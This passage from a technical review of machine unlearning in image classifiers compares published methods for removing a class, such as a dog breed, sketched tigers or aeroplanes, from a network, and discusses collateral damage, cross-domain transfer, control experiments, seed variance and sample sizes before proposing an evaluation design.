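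Some damage to similar breeds may be unavoidable because they share evidence, such as a long coat, which an edit cannot delete for one breed and keep for another. The results of Wybitul and colleagues support this, since more shared evidence led to more damage.

Even the two-stage method seems to have the same trade-off. Without the penalty on the distribution of losses, accuracy on the other fish was 87.00% instead of 78.17%, but accuracy on aquarium fish rose to about 14%. Cheng and colleagues also tried to make a network forget celebrity photographs of women who were neither young nor wearing glasses, while preserving accuracy on women in the same class who were young or wore glasses. These two groups are much more alike than different kinds of fish are. Accuracy on the first group was still 25.48% after forgetting, and accuracy on the second fell from 89.93% to 75.05%.

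Some of the measured damage, however, depends on the network or the method. Kodge and colleagues used the same α settings for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, and accuracy on the forgotten class was zero in both. But the five neighbour breeds lost 26.4 points of accuracy in one network and 11.6 in the other. If suppressing the class's output is enough, logit masking avoids this loss entirely.

The fish experiment helps to explain how an edit can leave similar classes intact. The edited network rejects aquarium fish but accepts other fish, so it must still distinguish them. Its score for "fish" alone would separate most aquarium fish from the rest. Similar classes are unharmed because the network has kept, or even sharpened, information about the class it was meant to forget.

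Representational removal is more demanding, but a retrained model meets that standard by definition. If an edited model loses more than the retrained model does, the extra loss must therefore be avoidable in principle, though a quick edit based on only a few photographs may be unable to avoid it.

The argument that damage is unavoidable is strongest when the goal is to make the network's features useless for recognising the forget class. Gao and colleagues used probes to show that even a network never trained on a class has features that separate it from others. Those features come from the retained classes, so removing them would necessarily damage features used to recognise those classes.

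The terrier experiment did not measure the accuracy of a retrained ViT-B/16 on the five neighbour breeds. If that accuracy were close to the original model's 80.8%, a better edit could avoid nearly all of the 26.4-point loss.

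## Transfer tests: new images, domains and tasks

An edit may work on the dataset used to make it but fail elsewhere, so transfer tests use images that played no part in the edit. For the Tibetan terrier, the simplest test uses new photographs of the breed from the same source. A harder test uses images of the breed from another domain, or kind of picture, such as drawings or clip art. Researchers can also measure how useful the network's features still are for a new task, such as classifying a different collection of animal photographs.

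### New photographs of the same class

Testing only on training photographs can overstate how much a network has forgotten. Cheng and colleagues tried to remove dogs from a network's "mammals" class by fine-tuning it. Accuracy on dog photographs from the original training set fell from 99.53% to 90.72%, but accuracy on new dog photographs fell by only about one point. The network had lost most of its advantage on familiar photographs but could still recognise dogs almost as well as before.

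Some edits also work better on the photographs they were fitted to than on new ones. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed at least 100 classes at a time from ImageNet classifiers. One method they tested, SCAR, moves the features of photographs from the classes being removed towards those of wrong classes. In one test, accuracy on the classes being removed was still 29.0% for training photographs and 33.4% for new ones. Networks normally do better on their training photographs, so the reversal suggests that part of the edit was specific to those photographs.

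Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found the same problem in language models that accept images. In their examples, the models seemed to forget the removed concept more, and retain other concepts more, on the images used for the edit than on new images of the same things. The gap was much larger when a picture showed the concept than when text named it, probably because a landmark can look different in every picture. None of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed fully separated the images used for editing from those used for testing.

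### Removing sketched tigers

In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (August 2026) tested whether removing a class in one style also removes it in others. They used 26 classes from DomainNet, an image collection, in four of its styles: photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. In separate experiments, they removed sketches of tigers, of lions and of scissors.

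Their network is an energy-based model, which gives every pairing of an image x with a label y a number called its energy:

E(x, y) = w · (f(x) ⊙ e(y)) + b

Here f(x) is a list of 128 features, e(y) is a learned list of 128 numbers for the label, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The network predicts the label with the lowest energy. Multiplying w by e(y) gives one row of weights per label, so this is an ordinary classifier head with the sign reversed.

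The edit trains the last stage of a ResNet-18 and the layers after it. For sketched tigers, it raises the energy of "tiger" above that of every other label. It also keeps the energies of retained images close to their original values, maintains a gap between the energies of forgotten and retained images, and stops all energies from growing too large.

Another term deliberately spreads the forgetting to retained images that resemble the sketched tigers. It measures each image's resemblance using DINOv2, a separate vision network, and raises the energy of the image's correct label in proportion. The retained images include tigers in the other three styles, as well as lions.

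The table shows accuracy after each edit. Before the edits, retain accuracy was about 96%.

| Removed sketches | Model | Sketches of the class | Other styles of the class | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Retrained | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Tiger | Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| Tiger | Energy method | 3.9% | 16.3% | 76.7% |
| Lion | Retrained | 53.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
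| Lion | Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Lion | Energy method | 0.6% | 1.5% | 80.9% |
| Scissors | Retrained | 45.1% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Scissors | Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.4% |
| Scissors | Energy method | 0.0% | 0.8% | 77.2% |

Forgetting carried over to the other styles almost completely for lions and scissors, and largely for tigers. The similarity term directly trained some of this transfer, and Ahmed and colleagues do not report accuracy on the other styles without it. Gradient ascent is better evidence because it trained only on the sketches and had no such term, yet accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to zero in every style. General damage to the networks cannot explain all of that drop, since they still classified at least 70% of the retained images correctly.

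This is a success only if the goal is to remove the whole concept of a tiger. If the goal is to delete the data on sketched tigers, the energy method removed far too much. The retrained model never saw a sketched tiger, but it still recognised 80.1% of them because it had learned about tigers from the other styles. The researchers present the drop in recognition of tigers in those other styles as a success, although their formal goal included leaving it unchanged.

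Logit masking would also pass this test, because all four styles share the label "tiger", so passing it does not show that the concept was removed from the network's representations. In one variant, the researchers froze the ResNet-18 and trained only the layers after it. Accuracy on sketched tigers still fell to 39.4%, which means much of the forgetting required no change to the convolutional layers. A stricter test would be to train a linear probe on the edited network's features for each style and compare it with a probe trained on a retrained model's features.

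### How far the damage spread

Removing tigers lowered accuracy on lions, the most similar retained class, by 75%. Removing scissors lowered accuracy on pliers by 46%. However, removing lions lowered accuracy on tigers by only 9%, although the measured similarity of the two animals was almost the same in both directions. Removing tigers lowered accuracy by a median of 28% on retained classes above a similarity threshold and by a median of 11% on the rest.

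Ahmed and colleagues' figures suggest that this spread is larger and affects more classes than they say. They describe it as small and mostly limited to the nearest neighbour, but removing tigers lowered retain accuracy by 19.3 points. If the 25 retained classes count equally and the 75% loss for lions is in percentage points, lions account for only 3 of those points, and the other 24 classes lost about 17 points each on average. The median loss of 11% among the least similar classes is also not small.

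The researchers also write that the class most similar to the removed one always lost the most accuracy. But when they removed lions, accuracy on the remaining classes fell by an average of 15 points, while accuracy on tigers fell by 9%. Unless they measured these losses on different images, accuracy must have fallen more on some less similar classes than on tigers.

The similarity term caused part of the damage, since in these runs it acted on every retained class. Switching it off in a comparison on tigers raised retain accuracy from 77.9% to 82.8%, but also raised accuracy on the sketched tigers from 3.9% to 26.4%. The correlation between a class's similarity to tigers and its loss fell from 0.76 to 0.63. Some damage still spread to similar classes without it, but the comparison does not separate the effect of removing the term from the effect of weaker forgetting.

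In a separate experiment without the term, the researchers removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn. Forget accuracy fell to zero every time, while average retain accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 68.7%. The method can therefore cause much less damage, at least in a ten-class network that was not very accurate before the removal.

### What a failure in another domain can mean

Forgetting does not always carry over between domains. *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to stop CLIP from recognising objects of any class when they appear in one particular style. When sketches were the target, accuracy on them fell from 72.54% to 20.64%, while accuracy on clip art and paintings changed by no more than 1%.

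In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 to remove aeroplanes from a version of CLIP. Accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 81.3% to 7.6% in CIFAR-10, but only from 53.6% to 49.8% in ImageNet. They counted this as a success because they wanted to limit the edit to CIFAR-10, but it would be a failure if the goal were to remove aeroplanes altogether.

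A failure like this can mean that the edit missed one of the ways the model recognises the concept. CLIP might recognise aeroplanes in sharp photographs by their windows and engines, which are barely visible in a picture 32 pixels wide, so an edit based on CIFAR-10 might miss those features. It can also mean that the edit fits its sample too closely. CLIP needs larger pictures, so the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurred them, and the edit may have suppressed aeroplanes only in pictures blurred in this way.

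If an edit removes a concept in one domain but not in another, it may depend on the particular photographs used to fit it, or it may miss a pathway that those photographs never activated. Testing the edit on new photographs from the original source helps to distinguish these explanations. An edit that depends on the particular photographs should fail there too, while a missed pathway may show up only in the other domain. But an edit can also depend on something the whole source shares, such as blur, so the next step would be to refit it on more varied photographs, including some from the new domain. If the network still recognises the concept in new photographs from that domain, the method is probably missing a pathway.

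Another possible explanation in this case is that averaging the weights restored some of CLIP's ability to recognise aeroplanes. After the edit, Zhang and colleagues averaged the new weights with the original ones to restore CLIP's general abilities, choosing the mixture that gave the best accuracy on a small calibration set.

Low accuracy in a new domain can also be misleading. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on ImageNet aeroplanes to 0.2%, but it also reduced accuracy on all of ImageNet from 59.8% to 0.1%. The network had stopped working, so the result doesn't show how well the removal of aeroplanes transferred. Any test in a new domain therefore has to include retained classes from that domain.

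### When the label is broader than the concept

Suppose someone wants to remove terriers from a classifier whose only label for them is "dog". The classifier has no terrier score to mask, and a network retrained without terrier images would probably still call most terriers dogs.

Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on CIFAR-100 with a network that sorted images into only 20 broad groups. They removed "boy" and "girl" from the group "people". In another test, they removed cars from a CIFAR-10 network that put cars and trucks in one group. The table shows how many of the removed photographs each network still assigned to the right group.

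| Model | Boys and girls labelled "people" | Cars labelled with the car and truck group |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 88.22% | 87.76% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.67% | 94.67% |
| Random relabelling | 80.11% | 53.69% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.78% | 5.76% |

When the aim is to delete data, fine-tuning comes within seven points of the correct forget accuracy, while gradient ascent misses it by more than 80. Gradient ascent does better when the aim is to make the network reject the removed photographs. Low forget accuracy is therefore a sign of success only when the label and the concept match, or when the goal is for the network to give the wrong broad label.

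Rejecting terriers while accepting other dogs also requires a distinction absent from the original labels. Zhu and colleagues found that a network trained on broad groups mixes the features of the classes within a group, so forgetting one class tends to disturb the others. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they tried to make CLIP stop matching marmosets with the word "monkey". Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on marmosets from 51.0% to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on three other kinds of monkey from 54.7% to 0.9%.

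Their own method ranks layers by how much they matter for recognizing marmosets compared with the other monkeys, edits the highest-ranked ones, retrains on the other monkeys and then averages the weights as described above. It reduced accuracy on marmosets to zero and left accuracy on the other monkeys at 50.2%. Accuracy on all of ImageNet fell by 5.3 points, but on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs, it fell from 68.9% to 45.2%. Collateral damage can therefore also look much smaller on the dataset used for the edit than on another one.

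The opposite mismatch occurs when someone wants to remove all dogs but supplies only photographs of terriers. Zhu and colleagues tried to remove all people using only photographs of boys and girls. After gradient ascent, a network with separate labels for the five kinds of people still classified 21.38% of people correctly, compared with 6.00% for a network with the single label "people". When they tried to remove cars and trucks using only photographs of cars, the figures were 40.82% and 8.69%. How far forgetting spreads therefore depends partly on how the original labels grouped the classes.

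To find the rest of the concept, the method first runs gradient ascent on the supplied photographs and identifies which other classes change most. It then removes those classes from the retained data and trains on what remains. This reduced accuracy on people to zero in the network with the single label, and accuracy on test photographs of the retained classes was about one point below the retrained model's. But the number of classes to find was known in advance in these experiments, which it would not be for a concept as loosely defined as "terrier".

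### A new task for the old features

Kim and colleagues tested whether features learned on ImageNet still work for other tasks after removing classes from a network. They mainly used a ResNet-50, from which they removed 100, 200 or 300 ImageNet classes. The new tasks came from Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object in four styles), CUB (200 bird species) and a 126-class version of DomainNet.

They compared each edited network with a retrained one in two ways. The output score uses the gaps in accuracy on the forget and retained classes, for both training and test photographs:

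output score = (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)(1 − g₃)(1 − g₄)

where each g is one of the four gaps, written as a fraction. The representation score uses only the new tasks:

representation score = (1 − gap in nearest-neighbour accuracy) × CKA

For nearest-neighbour accuracy, each test photograph gets the most common label among the five labelled photographs with the most similar features. CKA, introduced earlier, measures how closely the two networks match in which photographs they represent as similar. Both scores are 1 for a perfect match.

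The choice of forget classes matters a lot. If researchers remove 100 random classes, many similar ones remain, and a retrained model learns much the same features from them. On the birds, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 43.4% for the original network and 36.9% for the retrained model. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 ImageNet classes whose average features most resembled those of the bird species. A model retrained without those classes reached only 23.9%, which made it much easier to detect an edited network that had kept its old features.

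The table shows the results of that harder test. Pseudo-labelling trains the network to give each forget-class photograph the retained label that the original network scored highest. DUCK moves each photograph's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Contrastive unlearning is designed to separate the features of the forget classes from those of the retained classes.

| Model | Output score | Representation score | Nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds | CKA with the retrained model |
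|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.9% | 1.00 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 37.3% | 0.75 |
| DUCK | 0.85 | 0.71 | 33.6% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.60 | 34.5% | 0.67 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.49 | 0.05 | 13.7% | 0.05 |
| SCAR | 0.47 | 0.63 | 38.5% | 0.74 |

Of the nine methods in the study, pseudo-labelling ranks first when judged by output, but DUCK ranks first when judged by representation. Switching from output to representation also moves SCAR from fifth to third and contrastive unlearning from fourth to last. With 300 bird-like classes removed, pseudo-labelling had a forget accuracy of 0.9% on new photographs, and its retain accuracy was within a percentage point of the retrained model's. But 35.8% of the birds could still be identified from its features, compared with 14.0% from the retrained model's.

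A high representation score can also be misleading, because an unedited network may get one too. Kim and colleagues do not score the original network, but applying their formula to its published figures would give it 0.81 in the test that removes 100 random classes. Fine-tuning gets the same score, and the best method gets only slightly more, at 0.85. In the harder bird test, the original network would score 0.56, which leaves more room to detect an improvement. A test on a single dog breed would have the same problem, as it would with linear probes.

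Some of the failures may also be due to how the researchers ran the methods. After the removal of 100 random classes, random relabelling and SalUn had retain accuracies of only 13.0% and 19.1%. However, the researchers ran both methods on forget-class photographs alone, and SalUn normally trains on retained ones too. Contrastive unlearning collapsed when the researchers removed 100 bird-like classes, but not when they removed 200, where its CKA was 0.64 and its nearest-neighbour accuracy was 28.2%. The collapse may therefore reflect unsuitable training settings more than a basic flaw in the method.

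The researchers chose the settings for random classes and reused them for the similar ones. Such choices can change which method performs better. In Chew and colleagues' experiments on language models that accept images, one unlearning method clearly beat another at a learning rate of 0.00001 but did worse at 0.00005.

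## Controls, sample sizes and a full evaluation for one dog breed

Suppose an edit lowers a classifier's accuracy on Tibetan terriers to zero and its accuracy on Lhasa apsos from 80% to 72%. The edit may have removed Tibetan terrier features and damaged some that the two breeds share. But a crude disturbance of the network might have had the same effect, and the drop for Lhasa apsos may be chance, since it is only four photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Telling these explanations apart requires control experiments and larger samples.

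### Null edits

A null edit has the same form and size as the real edit but does not target the forget class. Without one, researchers may attribute an effect to their choice of directions or channels when any similar edit would have produced it. For example, damping random channels cut accuracy on aeroplanes to 15%.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this control on the language model BERT. The study removed grammatical information from BERT's features with INLP, measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and added LEACE. BERT's accuracy before any edit was 94.12%.

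| Information removed | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after the edit | Accuracy after the null edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Grammatical relations | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
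| Parts of speech, 12 types | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

In the first two rows, the null edit did more damage than the real one. BERT's features have 768 dimensions, so removing 765 random directions leaves only three. The large drop after INLP is therefore no evidence that BERT relied on grammar. The smaller drops after LEACE are much better evidence, because removing as many random directions as LEACE did had almost no effect.

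For an edit that removes a single direction, by contrast, removing a random direction is too weak a control. A random direction in ResNet-50's feature space accounts for 1/2,048 of the features' variance on average, so projecting it out will nearly always look harmless. A fair null edit should move the photographs' features as far as the real edit does, as the size-matched nulls for MambaVision did.

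One null edit is not enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results with random directions varied so much that a single draw could support a false conclusion. With 19 null edits, the real edit would outperform all of them by luck only one time in 20.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether an edit had removed more than its target. They gave BERT the deleted labels back as extra inputs and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.78% for grammatical relations, so that edit had destroyed other information too. For a dog breed, one could append an extra feature to the edited ones, set to 1 for Tibetan terriers and 0 for everything else, then train a new head. If accuracy on Lhasa apsos stayed low, the edit must have removed evidence needed to recognise them. A second head trained without the extra feature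 would show how much of any recovery came from retraining alone.

### Shuffled labels and random photographs

A probe can score well because the features contain the information or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the second effect by assigning each word in a vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence that the features contained the information.

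*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this one because it gives each word one fixed label, while a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Photographs do not recur as words do, so image studies usually shuffle the labels photograph by photograph. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025), probes trained on shuffled ImageNet labels scored between 0.02% and 0.20% on test photographs, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

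Testing on new photographs is essential because a linear probe can fit its training photographs even when the labels are random. If the labels on 1,300 photographs of Tibetan terriers and 1,300 of other dogs are shuffled, a probe with 2,048 features can almost certainly still separate the two labelled groups perfectly. On new photographs its AUROC should be about 0.5, and a clearly higher value would suggest an error such as duplicate photographs in the training and test sets. Shuffled labels cannot replace the retrained model, because they do not measure how much a probe can learn from general dog features.

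Looking for a concept's direction carries the same danger. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which trains a linear classifier to separate photographs of a concept, such as stripes, from random photographs, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The TCAV score is the share of a class's photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. *α-TCAV* (2026) describes a score near 1 as a positive influence and one near 0.5 as neutral.

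Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues warn that two sets of random photographs also produce a direction. In the last layer before the head, the class score is a weighted sum of the features, so a step in a given direction changes it by the same amount for every photograph. The TCAV score in that layer is therefore always 0 or 1 (unless the step changes nothing), and a direction between two random sets will get a perfect score of 1 about half the time.

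Their remedy is to repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept photographs and new random ones, and to test whether the average score differs from 0.5. A meaningless concept can still pass this test. Suppose the "concept" is itself a random set of photographs whose average class score happens to be one standard deviation above the mean for such sets. If the direction is the difference between the two sets' means, the TCAV score will be 1 in about 84% of runs. Over 500 runs, the average score would differ from 0.5 by a highly significant margin.

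The control therefore has to vary the concept photographs too. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with the scores of directions trained on pairs of random sets. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that TCAV's test understates how much random directions vary, and instead shuffles the labels of the concept photographs to see what scores arise by chance. Before erasing a "Tibetan terrier direction", a researcher could use either method to check whether it does more than a direction fitted to arbitrary photographs.

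### Trivial baselines and equal tuning

Logit masking is a quick baseline that helps avoid mistaking output suppression for removal. The unedited network is also a useful baseline, because if it passes a removal test, that test cannot detect failure.

Competing methods also need equal tuning, or a new method may look better only because the others were run with poor settings. Muizz and colleagues tried 100 settings for UnAct and 90 for each competitor. The best threshold α for SSD was 8 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100. When they chose SSD's settings using the other two datasets, it was over 30 points from the retrained model on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, compared with about half a point or less after proper tuning.

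They chose all these settings on the same test photographs they used for the final results, which favours every method, especially those with many settings. They also found a rule that needs no retrained model, which is to choose the setting with the highest retain accuracy among those with zero forget accuracy. In eight of nine cases, this gave the same setting as comparing with retrained models. For a dog breed, the rule would need an extra term for neighbour classes, because damage to those classes barely changes retain accuracy.

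### Results from a single trained network

Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the photographs. A number called the training seed determines these choices, and an unlearning seed does the same for the edit. Researchers often train one network and edit it several times with different unlearning seeds. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that this practice can be very misleading.

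The experiments removed whole classes from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, and finer classes within CIFAR-20's broad ones. For each removal, the experiments compared 11 edits to one trained network with one edit to each of 11 separately trained networks. The two sets of results differed most for SSD and LFSSD, a version of SSD that needs no labels. These methods involve little or no randomness, so repeated edits to one network gave almost identical results and made the methods look reliable, but results varied widely across separately trained networks.

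An expanded version of the study used 75 training seeds, ten unlearning seeds for each, and five forget classes in each setting. If I is the number of training seeds and J the number of unlearning seeds per trained network, the variance of the average result is

σ²(training) / I + σ²(unlearning) / (I × J)

Using more unlearning seeds reduces only the error that comes from the unlearning seed, not the error that comes from the choice of network. For UNSIR's forget accuracy after removing a whole class, the variance averaged 38.6 between networks and 22.9 between unlearning seeds. With ten edits of one network, the standard error would appear to be about 1.5 points, but it would actually be 6.4. Editing ten networks once each would reduce it to 2.5.

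The table shows how many training seeds each method would need for a 95% confidence interval two points wide after removing a whole class, averaged over forget classes and datasets.

| Method | Training seeds for forget accuracy | Training seeds for retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 1 | 1 |
| Bad Teacher | 12 | 1 |
| UNSIR | 184 | 1 |
| LFSSD, original code | 1 | 43 |
| LFSSD, corrected code | 1 | 1 |
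| SSD, original code | 2 | 494 |
| SSD, corrected code | 1,749 | 358 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between classes. For SSD's retain accuracy with the original code, the average was 494 and the standard deviation across classes and datasets was 752. A study could therefore find SSD stable or unstable depending on which classes it removed.

The correction concerns how SSD measures a weight's importance. SSD should square each photograph's gradient and then average the squares, but the original code averages the gradients over a batch before squaring. If two photographs in a batch have gradients of 3 and −3, the correct importance is 9, but the original code gives 0. Its result also depends on which photographs share a batch. When Muizz and colleagues removed the "baby" class from CIFAR-100 with SSD's default settings, retain accuracy was 72.8% with batches of 64 photographs,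 6.1% with 256 and 2.0% with 512. Such details may explain some of the conflicting results for SSD in other studies.

Lanyon and colleagues report that the corrected code made both methods more stable and brought them closer to retraining. Their retain accuracy figures fit this claim, but SSD's forget accuracy varied far more after the correction. They did not retune SSD's threshold, so the corrected version may have been too weak for some networks.

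They recommend using several training seeds, ideally many. Unlearning seeds still matter for some methods. When random relabelling removed a finer class within a broad one, the unlearning seed caused about six times as much variance in forget accuracy as the training seed.

Similar instability appears with other data and methods. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) removed individual people from classifiers of celebrity faces, using ten seeds and a retrained model for each. In a vision transformer, fine-tuning lowered retain accuracy by an average of 22.7 points relative to retraining, with a standard deviation of 23.5. With random relabelling, the average difference was 0.2 points and the standard deviation 0.05. Random relabelling varied so little that one run would have been enough, but establishing that required several runs.

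Larger comparisons are feasible on small datasets. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 methods with ten initialisations each, which involved more than 100,000 models.

### What 50 photographs can show

Suppose an edited network recognises none of the 50 Tibetan terriers in ImageNet's validation set. If its true accuracy on the breed is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

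p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

Even if the edited classifier recognizes none of the Tibetan terriers in the test, its true accuracy on the breed could be as high as 5.8%, or about one in 17, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 photographs with no correct answers.

Damage to a neighbour class is even harder to measure. If a network recognises 80% of Lhasa apsos, the standard error of its accuracy on 50 photographs is

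√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 5.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either way, so a single breed's accuracy cannot reveal a loss of a few points.

### Paired comparisons and pooling

Testing both networks on the same photographs gives a more precise comparison, because the difficulty of each photograph is then the same for both. The drop from 80% to 72% could look like this:

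| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the edit | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong before the edit | 1 | 9 |

Only the six photographs whose result changed contain information about the difference. If n is the number of photographs, b the number lost and c the number gained, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 4.8 points, compared with 8.5 if each network had seen different photographs. McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than expected from chance. If each change were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time, so this drop could easily be chance. Even with no gains, it would take six losses, or 12 points, to reach the usual 5% threshold. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test for the same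 reason, since its questions are identical before and after the edit.

Pooling similar breeds makes smaller losses detectable. If ten neighbour classes each had the results in the table, there would be 50 losses and 10 gains among 500 photographs. The average drop would still be 8 points, but its standard error would be 1.5, giving a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 11 points.

By the same formula, the 26.4-point loss that Kodge and colleagues found in ViT-B/16 is too large to be explained by sampling error. They did not publish the paired results, but the standard error could not have exceeded 4.8 points, no matter how the predictions for individual photographs changed.

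A study should also report every class separately, but testing many classes produces false alarms. At the 5% threshold, about six of the 117 other dog breeds could appear to change by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The classifier would then have to lose at least 13 correct answers on a breed's 50 photographs, or 26 percentage points, before the loss counted as significant.

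Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet for each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy changed by more or less than the overall average. Setting half the weights to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but the change in 170 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the average. About 50 would do so by chance at a 5% threshold, so most of these differences were probably real. Storing the weights with fewer digits significantly affected only 58 classes, hardly more than expected by chance.

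Dog breeds may be especially vulnerable to such edits. Hooker and colleagues asked people to describe photographs whose most common label changed after pruning. About 44% of these photographs required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of other photographs.

Testing more networks doesn't make up for having too few photographs. Thirty networks tested on the same 50 photographs of Lhasa apsos show how much results vary with training, but those photographs may be unusually easy or hard to classify. Suppose that after an edit, 7.5% of a breed's photographs go from being classified correctly to incorrectly and 2.5% go the other way, so accuracy falls by five percentage points. Detecting that drop 80% of the time would take about 300 photographs of the breed if the original and edited networks are tested on the same ones, or about 1,100 per network if they are tested on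 different ones.

### The edit-by-class matrix

Applying the same method to other breeds shows whether a result is specific to the Tibetan terrier. Dehghani and colleagues removed ten classes, one at a time, with Boundary Shrink, which trains a network to give each photograph of the forget class its nearest wrong label. A linear probe recognised between 36% and 78% of the removed class, and relearning from five photographs restored between 18% and 76%. The class with the highest probe score was also the hardest to restore by relearning, so a study of only that class could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the test.

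An edit-by-class matrix has a row for each breed removed and a column for each breed tested. The made-up example below shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Breed removed | Tibetan terrier | Lhasa apso | Shih-Tzu | Beagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan terrier | −80 | −20 | −12 | −2 |
| Lhasa apso | −18 | −78 | −14 | −1 |
| Shih-Tzu | −10 | −19 | −82 | −2 |
| Beagle | −1 | −11 | −2 | −85 |
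| None (average of null edits) | −1 | −10 | −1 | −1 |

The diagonal shows how well the recipe removes each breed. The Lhasa apso loses 20 points when the recipe removes the Tibetan terrier, but it also loses 11 when the recipe removes beagles and 10 after the null edits. About half of the 20-point loss therefore comes from the breed's general fragility, and the rest is specific to removing a similar dog. Without the beagle and null-edit comparisons, a reader would attribute the whole loss to damage to shared features.

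Researchers should choose the breeds before seeing any results. Muizz and colleagues fixed five forget classes per dataset in advance. They separately tested three classes on which SSD had reportedly failed, and left these out of the averages so that known failures would not distort the comparison.

### A proposed evaluation for the Tibetan terrier

The following design is a proposal based on the evidence above, not an established protocol. The numbers are examples that researchers could change, but only before the edit.

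1. State whether the goal is to delete data or to remove a capability.
2. Choose 20 neighbour classes with a public ImageNet classifier, using both its confusions and the similarity of its features. Pair classes of similar closeness and randomly assign one of each pair to tuning and the other to reporting. Publish both lists.
3. Hold back 500 training photographs of the Tibetan terrier and of each neighbour, out of the 1,300 or fewer that ImageNet provides. Use 100 for tuning, 100 for training probes and relearning, and 300 for the final tests. Fit the edit only to photographs from the rest of the training set.
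4. Train five networks on all the classes and five without Tibetan terriers. At the 44 hours that Jeon and colleagues needed for one ResNet-50, this would take about 440 hours.
5. Choose the settings using only the tuning photographs and the ten tuning neighbours. If the method protects particular neighbours during the edit, protect only these ten.
6. Fix the settings, edit all five original networks and run the final tests once.

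None of the networks has trained on the held-back photographs, so the retained classes do not look artificially compact when a probe learns from them. These photographs also make the final tests more precise. Zero correct answers on 300 Tibetan terriers would put an upper limit of 1% on the true accuracy, and ten reporting neighbours would supply 3,000 photographs. If a given network's answers on 12% of those changed between right and wrong, the standard error of its average change would be about 0.6 percentage points. However, holding photographs back leaves fewer of these breeds for training the networks.

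| Question | Test | Comparison | Result that would count against success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network still name the breed? | 300 new photographs of Tibetan terriers | A true accuracy of at most 1% | Any correct answer, since the upper limit would then exceed 1% |
| Which labels do the photographs get instead? | Labels for the same 300 photographs | Retrained networks | Far fewer go to the breeds that retrained networks choose |
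| Do the features still separate the breed? | AUROC of a linear probe, against all classes and against each neighbour | Retrained and masked networks, plus shuffled labels | A higher AUROC than the retrained networks have |
| How easily does recognition return? | Relearning from 5 and 50 photographs, with 20 random draws of each | Retrained networks with the same new row in the head | Faster or fuller recovery than in the retrained networks |
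| Did the choice of directions or channels matter? | 19 size-matched null edits | The real edit | A null edit that removes the breed as well with no more damage |
| Did similar classes suffer? | Paired accuracy on the ten reporting neighbours, pooled and separate | Original, masked and retrained networks | A confidence interval that allows a loss of more than 2 points beyond retraining |
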